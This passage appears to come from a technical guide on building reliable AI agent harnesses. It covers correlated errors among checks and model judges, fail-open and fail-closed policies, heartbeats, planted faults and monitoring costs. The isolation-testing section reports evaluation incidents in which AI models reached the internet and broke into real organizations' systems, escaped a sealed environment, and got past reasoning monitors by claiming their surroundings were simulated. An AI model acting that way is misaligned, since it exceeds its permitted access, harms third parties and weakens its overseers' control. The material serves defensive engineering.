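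The tests on real APIs show how much this matters for recovery. The developers tried two of SilentGuard's checks separately. The value-swap check works on results. It sends the query again with a different filter value, and if the count stays the same, the service has probably ignored the filter. The parameter check works on requests and rejects any parameter that isn't on the service's published list. The agents had the altered documentation in both cases:

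| Check | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value swap | 17.8% | 25.7% | 55.2% |
| Parameter list | 21.0% | 70.8% | 7.0% |

In the remaining runs, the agents ran out of turns. Both checks left about a fifth of the answers wrong, but the parameter check led to almost three times as many correct ones, most likely because its error message identified the bad parameter and listed the valid ones, so the agent could correct its query. After a failed value swap, the agent learned only that the filter had no effect.

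The parameter check didn't help when the developers gave agents the right parameter name with the wrong date format. The service ignored the date, and every answer was wrong. Adding the value-swap check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct because the agents mostly gave no count. An engineer investigating such a case needs the same kind of detail that the agents lacked. If the bookkeeper reports that €9,400 doesn't match the ledger and the log contains "page 2 timed out", the engineer can go straight to the wrapper instead of testing each layer in turn.

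## How much does redundancy help?

Any single check misses some faults, so designers often add a second or a third. Suppose three checks examine every answer, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another more likely, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the wrong answers get past all three.

But one cause can also defeat all three checks at once, as when none of them receives the second page of invoices. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *q* is each check's miss rate and *b* is the share of its misses that come from the common cause, the three checks together miss about

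*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)³

of the wrong answers. The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.0005, or about 2%, which is 20 times as many as with independent checks.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks | Three checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
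| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Extra checks shrink only the second term, so in the third row the last seven checks achieve almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that a single objection stops an answer, but this rule also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good answers, three independent checks together flag 14% of them. A majority vote would flag only 0.7% of good answers, but it would miss 2.8% of wrong ones even if the checks were independent.

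### Programs that fail together

Redundancy has a good record in hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spares help because physical parts wear out independently, but that redundancy doesn't automatically help with design mistakes. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write the program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority output.

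Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

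Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a line. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, because the specification was clear on both points. Versions from different universities also shared faults.

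Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study concluded only that redundant versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless, and its conclusion applied to one program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes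 through all three points, but a smaller circle can cover them if they form a long, flat triangle. Changing the language often didn't help, since 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. However, one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. It failed on about 1% of inputs, so an entry test with 1,000 cases instead of 200 would almost certainly have rejected it. Voting removed its errors but not errors that several programs shared. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, so nearly all of them seem to have had the same problem.

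In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found a partial benefit in a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs added 43% of the reliability it would have added if their failures were independent, and 27% when all three came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

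### Different models, same wrong answer

Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
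|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two people who had studied separately would agree more often than chance. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the paper attributes such agreement to a flawed test.

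Agreement on wrong answers can be even higher in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

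It isn't clear whether models' mistakes will become more independent as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they had different developers and designs. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The two studies measure different things, and wrong answer keys may explain part of the conflict. As models improve, questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models should agree on those questions.

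### How many votes does a panel have?

Shared errors matter especially when language models judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

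*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement to indicate an error. Of the panel's unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

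These questions are unusually debatable. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, but the nine-model panel was worth just 2.7 votes on those as well. Ten people are a fairer comparison than perfect independence, and Kohli estimates that they would be worth about 5.8 votes on the full set, more than twice as many as the nine models.

Adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 models on the same kinds of questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations on the practical task of identifying software packages that involve cryptography. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that if all models are equally correlated, adding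 more of them may reduce the error rate only to a fixed limit above zero. The term *bq* is the corresponding limit in the calculation for three checks.

The correlation also biases the judges' verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own developer. A second model is therefore least useful for catching the errors it shares with the first.

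### Hiding a fault until there are too many

Redundancy can also do harm. If two of three copies of a database give the right answer, a majority vote hides the third copy's fault. Users get the right answer, but nobody repairs the faulty copy unless its disagreement is recorded. Huang and colleagues warn that failed components can then accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate.

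Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of breaking in any month, independently of the others. If engineers repair every broken copy at the end of each month, the chance that at least two break in the same month during a year is about 0.36%. If the vote hides the faults and nobody repairs anything, the chance that at least two copies are broken by the end of the year is about 3.6%, or ten times as high. With two copies broken, a majority vote may choose the wrong answer or find no majority.

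The solution is to treat every outvoted result as an error signal, even when the user got the right answer. The voting program should record which copy disagreed and on what input, and someone should investigate if the same copy is outvoted repeatedly.

### More components, more exposure

Adding components can also increase the chance that a request meets a faulty one. If a request touches *n* components, each faulty with probability *p*, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, this is 0.1% for one component, about 1% for ten and 9.5% for 100.

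This formula applies when a request needs all the components to work. Redundancy is supposed to remove that requirement, because a system with a spare should need only one of the two. Huang and colleagues describe how cloud networks can lose this advantage. These networks have several core switches, which pass traffic between groups of servers. If a switch crashes, the network sends the traffic through another one, but it keeps using a switch that silently drops some packets, which is a gray failure.

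A simple request crosses one switch, so extra switches don't change its risk. A search request is different, because it may go to 100 servers at once and has to wait for nearly all of them. If each of its *m* messages takes a random path through one of *n* switches, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ.

If a search sends 100 messages, the chance that it uses any given switch is nearly 100% with four switches and still 99.8% with 16, so a single faulty switch can delay nearly all searches. If each switch has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty rises from 0.4% with four switches to 1.6% with 16.

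More switches still protect the network against crashes. The harm comes when the network can't detect faults and requests have to wait for every part. A long agent task has a similar problem. If one model server in 1,000 miscalculates and each of the task's 100 calls goes to a random server, the task has a 9.5% chance of using the bad one. Spare servers don't help unless something detects the fault and removes the bad server.

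### Choosing a second check

The value of a second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. If the first check misses 10% of wrong answers, adding a similar check that also misses 10%, with half of each check's misses due to shared causes, reduces the share that both miss to 5.3%. Adding a cruder check that misses 30% but shares no causes with the first reduces it to 3%.

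Li and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. The panels became more diverse, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replaced judges' errors had duplicated those of other members.

For the bookkeeper's balance, it helps to list what each possible check has in common with the original answer:

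| Second check on €9,400 | What it shares with the first answer | Would it reveal the missing page? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | The invoice list and the model | No |
| Ask another company's model | The invoice list | No |
| Add up the list with ordinary code | The invoice list | No |
| Ask the database for the customer's total | The database | Yes, if it calculates the total separately |
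| Compare the figure with the firm's ledger | Little, if someone keeps the ledger separately | Yes |

The first three checks can catch an arithmetic mistake in the total, but only different data can reveal that the list is incomplete. A different method helps when the data are right but the processing is wrong. For example, ordinary code doesn't share a language model's typical errors.

The second check also needs to run and report failures independently of the first. If both checks run on the same server, one crash can stop both, and if both send their alarms through the same broken program, neither alarm arrives. They should run under different conditions too, because several tests can all miss a bug that appears only in unusual sessions, like the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

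Engineers can estimate the overlap between two checks by planting faults and counting how many both miss. If each check misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults, independence predicts that both miss about ten. If both miss 40, they share causes. This method doesn't work well for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence where software has to be extremely reliable. If two checks each miss one fault in 1,000, independence predicts that both miss one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below that would take about three million faults without a joint miss.

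Finally, designers have to decide in advance what happens when two checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran a pair of separately written programs and could respond to a disagreement without determining which program was right. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing slats and flaps disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much for too long, and backup procedures let the crew continue safely. On railways around Gothenburg, any difference turned the signals red.

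Disagreement between model judges is also a reasonable way to choose cases for human review. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 90.9% of the questions where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. A simple majority vote can be a poor way to settle the disputed cases. If two models read the incomplete list and report €9,400 while the ledger shows €14,500, the wrong figure wins by two votes to one, even though the same missing page caused both errors.

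## What should a system do when a check fails or a signal stops?

When two checks disagree about Halden Marine's balance, or one of them never finishes, the harness still has to decide whether to proceed. A fail-open system lets the work continue, and a fail-closed system stops it. Programmers often make this choice without noticing, for example by writing a handler that logs a timeout and carries on, which is fail-open.

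### Three checks that time out

A content filter screens what goes into or comes out of a model. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes one that looks for attempts to get around a system's rules, for example by asking the model to talk only in encoded text. If such a filter doesn't respond in time, failing open lets messages through unfiltered. The chat keeps working, and most of those messages will be harmless. But if very long inputs make the filter time out, an attacker can use them to bypass it. Failing closed prevents this by blocking messages until the filter responds, but an attacker could then shut down the chat for everyone by overloading the filter. The choice therefore depends on what the filter is for. A filter for swear words can reasonably fail open, but one that blocks help with biological weapons should fail closed.

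The case for failing closed is stronger for a payment tool. OWASP, a foundation that ranks security risks in web applications, includes bad error handling in its 2025 list, under the name "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*). Secure Code Warrior, which trains programmers in security, recommends that an application that detects an error partway through a transaction roll back the whole transaction and start over. This works if a single database controls every step. If the money may already have left for another bank, the harness can't roll anything back, and starting over could pay the bill twice. Failing closed then means blocking further payments on that invoice until the harness finds out what happened to the first one.

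For a summary of meeting notes, failing open usually makes sense. If the program that compares the summary with the notes times out, the summary is probably still more useful than nothing, as long as the reader knows it wasn't checked.

The two policies also differ in how quickly people notice a broken check. When a fail-closed filter crashes, the chat stops and users complain, but when a fail-open filter crashes, everything looks normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The cause was not a crash but a setting meant for internal use, which had turned off both the blocking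 and the logging, so no flagged message reached a reviewer.

Anthropic later had a model review the messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap apparently did little harm, but it lasted 11 months because users had no reason to complain about a filter that wasn't blocking them.

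A fail-closed system also needs an alarm, because stopping can be silent if nobody is waiting for the result. Wu describes a new retry helper, meant to fix a silent failure, that passed failure codes on to the scripts that used it. Twenty scripts then stopped partway through without raising an alarm, which was a worse silent failure than the original.

### When is it worth withholding an answer?

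Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, given everything the harness knows about it. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a wrong answer and *C* the cost of needlessly stopping a correct one. Releasing the answer costs *pL* on average, and withholding it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The harness should therefore withhold the answer when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

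If only 5.6% of a detector's alarms are right, the threshold is 0.944 / 0.056 ≈ 17. A wrong release must cost about 17 times as much as a needless stop to justify withholding every answer that triggers an alarm. The 5.6% comes from the earlier example of an AI judge, in which 1% of runs were faulty. The same detector gives different thresholds when it doesn't run or raises no alarm:

| What the harness knows | Chance that the answer is wrong | Withhold if a wrong release costs more than |
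|---|---|---|
| The detector raised an alarm | 5.6% | 17 times a needless stop |
| The detector didn't run | 1% | 99 times a needless stop |
| The detector raised no alarm | 0.2% | about 480 times a needless stop |

The middle row assumes that timeouts happen at random. If faulty answers make the detector time out 20 times as often as good ones, about 17% of the answers with a timeout are faulty, and the threshold drops from 99 to about 5. Engineers can find out which case applies by checking a sample of these answers by hand.

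Suppose a payment reminder with a wrong balance costs the bookkeeper's firm €500, while a needless stop costs €20 because the reminder goes out late. The wrong reminder costs 25 times as much, so the harness should withhold the reminder after an alarm but not after a random timeout. After an alarm, the chance that the balance is wrong is 0.056, so releasing the reminder costs 0.056 × €500 = €28 on average, and withholding it costs 0.944 × €20 ≈ €19. If a person can reliably check the balance for €4, a review is cheaper than either.

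The rule assumes that withholding a wrong answer does no harm, so *L* should be the extra harm of a wrong answer compared with no answer. *C* can also grow during an outage. One late reminder is a small nuisance, but if the detector is down all week, no reminders go out and the firm may run short of cash. For rare disasters, nobody has a reliable figure for *L*, so the formula can't be used to decide how a biological weapons filter should fail. It only shows that a large enough loss justifies many needless stops.

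The harness should enforce the decision itself, because in the SilentGuard experiments agents usually reported a suspect count even after a warning.

### Partial results and other middle courses

A harness that has only page one of the invoices can report that Halden Marine owes at least €9,400 and that page two is missing, instead of giving €9,400 as the total or reporting nothing. The "at least" is correct unless page two contains credit notes, which would lower the total.

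The label marking a result as incomplete has to reach whatever program uses the result next. If the harness returns "balance: 9400" and a separate field "complete: false", a program that reads only the balance will miss the warning. Naming the field "partial_balance" would be safer, because a program that looks for "balance" would then find nothing and fail visibly.

For actions, the harness can prepare the work without carrying it out. It could save the reminder as a draft, retry the check for ten minutes and then send the bookkeeper a request. This limits the risk of a wrong message and the harm from a long stop, but it works only if she sees the request.

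Letting a check repair what it finds is riskier. Wu's daily audit used to correct the job schedule automatically, but a bug created a duplicate entry that came back three times. Wu then restricted the audit to reporting problems. Some automatic repairs are still reasonable, such as repeating a request that only reads data.

### Heartbeats that depend on the work

A job that has died can't report anything, so the alarm has to come from its missing heartbeat. In the Azure incidents, heartbeats continued while the real service was failing. To avoid this, a job can send the heartbeat as its last step, after it has verified its own work:

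```
digest = write_digest()
verify(digest)    # raises an exception if the digest is empty or old
deliver(digest)   # raises an exception if delivery fails
send_heartbeat()
```

If any of the first three lines raises an exception, the program never reaches the fourth. The heartbeat is also missing if the computer loses power or nobody scheduled the job, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee every fault. But "verify" can be too lenient, and someone might later move the heartbeat into a block that runs even after an error. The heartbeat would then be a forged signal, like the hard-coded "llm": true in Wu's weekly review. A job that runs correctly but finds nothing to report should still send a heartbeat, because otherwise a quiet day looks like a failure.

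An independent clock has to detect a missing heartbeat. If heartbeats normally arrive every *T* hours and the monitor allows a grace period of *G*, it raises the alarm *T* + *G* after the last heartbeat. A job that breaks immediately after a heartbeat goes undetected for that whole time, and one that breaks just before the next heartbeat is due goes undetected for about *G*. For a nightly digest with a two-hour grace period, the longest delay is 24 + 2 = 26 hours, plus up to another hour if the monitor checks only once an hour. By comparison, a monitoring script in Wu's system once stayed down for seven days.

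A shorter grace period detects failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the digest finishes at 1:10 one night and at 1:40 the next. The gap is 24 hours and 30 minutes, so a 15-minute grace period would raise an alarm about a healthy job. A long job can send a heartbeat after each verified step so that failures are detected sooner.

After the seven-day failure, Wu had the monitoring script update a heartbeat file and an independent job check the file's age. That job can also fail, but two monitors can check each other so that only a simultaneous failure goes unnoticed. A person who expects a daily message can also notice when it doesn't arrive.

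### Nine hours without an alarm

Wu's gateway, the program that sends the assistant's messages, was once down for nine hours. Three alarms should have reported this, but all of them failed:

- A filter for quiet hours suppressed alerts on both message channels, including the one for emergencies.
- A program that monitored the gateway wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody.
- A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

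The filter and the unread log lost real signals, and the restart script produced a forged one. The two message channels shared a filter, so the emergency channel offered no extra protection at night, although Wu calls the alarms independent.

Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on what it monitors, and alerts about the gateway now travel by a second route that the gateway can't take down. This is a good rule, because a broken gateway can't send an alert about its own failure. But it wouldn't have been enough here, because the same quiet-hours filter on the second route would have suppressed the alert again. Anthropic's missing logs are a clearer example of the problem Wu identified, because one setting disabled both the filter and the records that could have shown the filter was off.

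To find such dependencies, engineers can list everything an alert needs to reach a person, such as power, a network connection, a valid account, unused quota and a phone that isn't muted. They can then check which of these the watched component also needs or controls. If the bookkeeper's assistant reports problems only in its chat window, its reports won't reach anyone when the chat is down. An alarm that relies on a language model to write its text will fail when the model server fails.

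### Planting faults to test the checks

If a check never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the check may not work. In Wu's system, a planted fault exposed 67 empty checks, equal to about 8% of the 827 checks the system had at the end of the study.

Wu now tests every new check by introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then undoing the change. This also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, so they always gave the same result whatever the rest of the code contained.

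One successful test shows that a check can still catch a fault, but gives little information about how many it misses. If a check catches all of *n* planted faults, its miss rate for that kind of fault is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty faults without a miss therefore put the rate below 10%. The result doesn't extend to kinds of fault that nobody planted.

Engineers can also plant faults on a schedule, so that each alarm works as a heartbeat for the check. For example, a program could add an invoice with a wrong total for a fictitious customer every Monday. If no alarm arrives that day, something between the check and the person who should receive the alarm is broken. The fictitious customer should have no address or bank account, so that a missed fault does no harm.

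The test should check that the alert reaches the person who has to act on it, under the conditions in which a real alert might occur. A gateway fault planted at three in the morning could have revealed the quiet-hours filter, but the same test at noon would have passed.

### Testing isolation

A statement that a computer has no internet access is also a signal, and it can be false. In some cybersecurity evaluations, a model tries to break into practice computers, so evaluators usually disconnect the test environment from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet in three such evaluations and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

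According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

The statement in the prompt was a forged signal in the same sense as a hard-coded "complete: true", because it didn't come from a test of the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations, and monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A simple version of such a test would try to contact a server that the evaluators run on the open internet, both from the isolated computer and from an ordinary one:

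| Isolated computer | Ordinary computer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | Connects | The isolation has failed, so the evaluation shouldn't start |
| Doesn't connect | Connects | This path is closed |
| Doesn't connect | Doesn't connect | The test server may be down, so the test proves nothing |

The ordinary computer is meant to prevent the mistake that prolonged Wu's backup failure, where blank output from a blocked tool was mistaken for good news. The test also has to cover each path to the internet separately, because a computer that can't open websites directly may still get through using a service that installs software.

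A passed test describes the connection only at the time of the test, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluation partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since added a program that watches for unexpected internet access or escape attempts. When the program detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

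In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A connection test wouldn't have prevented this. To look for such weaknesses, Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

Anthropic's review of past runs was also a check, and it missed an incident. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar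 severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful test of the scan, much like catching planted faults. But with only four cases, a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic doesn't depend on that claim.

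### Deciding what to monitor

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes criteria for how much monitoring an agent needs. By real-time failure detection it means automated monitoring that follows an agent's behavior as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person. The nonprofit's three criteria are:

| Criterion | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
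|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; effects on health or safety | Scheduling; summaries |
| Reversibility | Payments; deleted data; sent messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances, or what the agent can do | Chooses and combines its own tools; remembers earlier sessions | Follows fixed workflows with predefined tools |

In the withholding rule, stakes and reversibility affect *L*, while a wider range of actions tends to raise *p* because it gives the agent more ways to go wrong. The criteria don't include numerical thresholds, and a task's category can be misleading about its stakes. A summary is usually low-stakes, but a summary of unpaid invoices becomes high-stakes if another program uses it to send payment reminders.

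Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches every failure. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which are already expensive. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe these costs in more detail. Srikumar is also the first author listed on the Partnership on AI report, so the two sources aren't independent. A bank that uses agents to sign up new clients would find it impractical to store every model call and tool call, and the records are scattered across companies that don't share them. Monitoring also raises computing costs. Anthropic's filters, which use AI to detect policy violations, once increased the cost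 of running its models by 23%. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one only on the small share that the first check flags.

Suppose a lighter check runs on every request and a heavier one runs only on requests the first one flags. If the first adds overhead *a* per request, the second adds *b*, and the first flags a share *f* of requests, the average overhead is *a* + *fb*. With invented values of *a* = 0.3%, *b* = 23% and *f* = 3%, the average is 0.3% + 0.03 × 23% ≈ 1%. However, the second check can't catch violations the first one misses. If the first misses 10% of violations, the two together miss at least 10%, however good the second is.

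People also have to review the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security monitoring centers experience burnout, and that staff routinely miss critical signals among the false alarms. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

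Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and logging only what is useful. They point out that network engineers sometimes record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a fault that affects millions of requests, but if a fault affects ten payments, there is only about a 1% chance that the sample includes any of them. Payments therefore need complete records, while a sample may be enough for meeting summaries.

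### Which practices address which signals?

For many of the practices below, the evidence comes from incidents in one system or from simulated faults.

| Problem | Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Search code for handlers that discard errors | Yuan and colleagues found 121 new bugs in nine systems this way |
| Lost | Pass the original cause through every layer | One two-day incident in Wu's system; no controlled test |
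| Lost | Send heartbeats after verified work and let an independent clock raise the alarm | The delay limit follows from arithmetic; Wu's incidents show the need but don't measure the benefit |
| Lost | Keep alarms separate from what they watch | Wu's nine-hour outage and the unlogged filter that The Next Web describes; no controlled test |
| Forged | Read back a change before reporting success or retrying | Duplicate actions fell from over 70% of runs to 20% in simulations by Mansoor and colleagues, with one small model |
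| Forged | Authenticate log records | The mathematics protects against later changes, but not against false records from someone with the key |
| Forged | Test isolation before every evaluation | Anthropic's own judgment after the incidents; no measured benefit |
| Misread | Record "access denied" separately from "empty" | The 60-day backup failure in Wu's system |
| Misread | Plant faults to test the checks | Exposed 67 empty checks in Wu's system |
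| Misread | Compare the answer with separate data | Indirect: Kohli's nine model judges, all reading the same text, were worth about two independent votes |
| Lost, forged or misread | Let the harness withhold answers that fail a check | Wrong counts fell from 74.0% to 1.7% with SilentGuard, on simulated faults that its check could detect |
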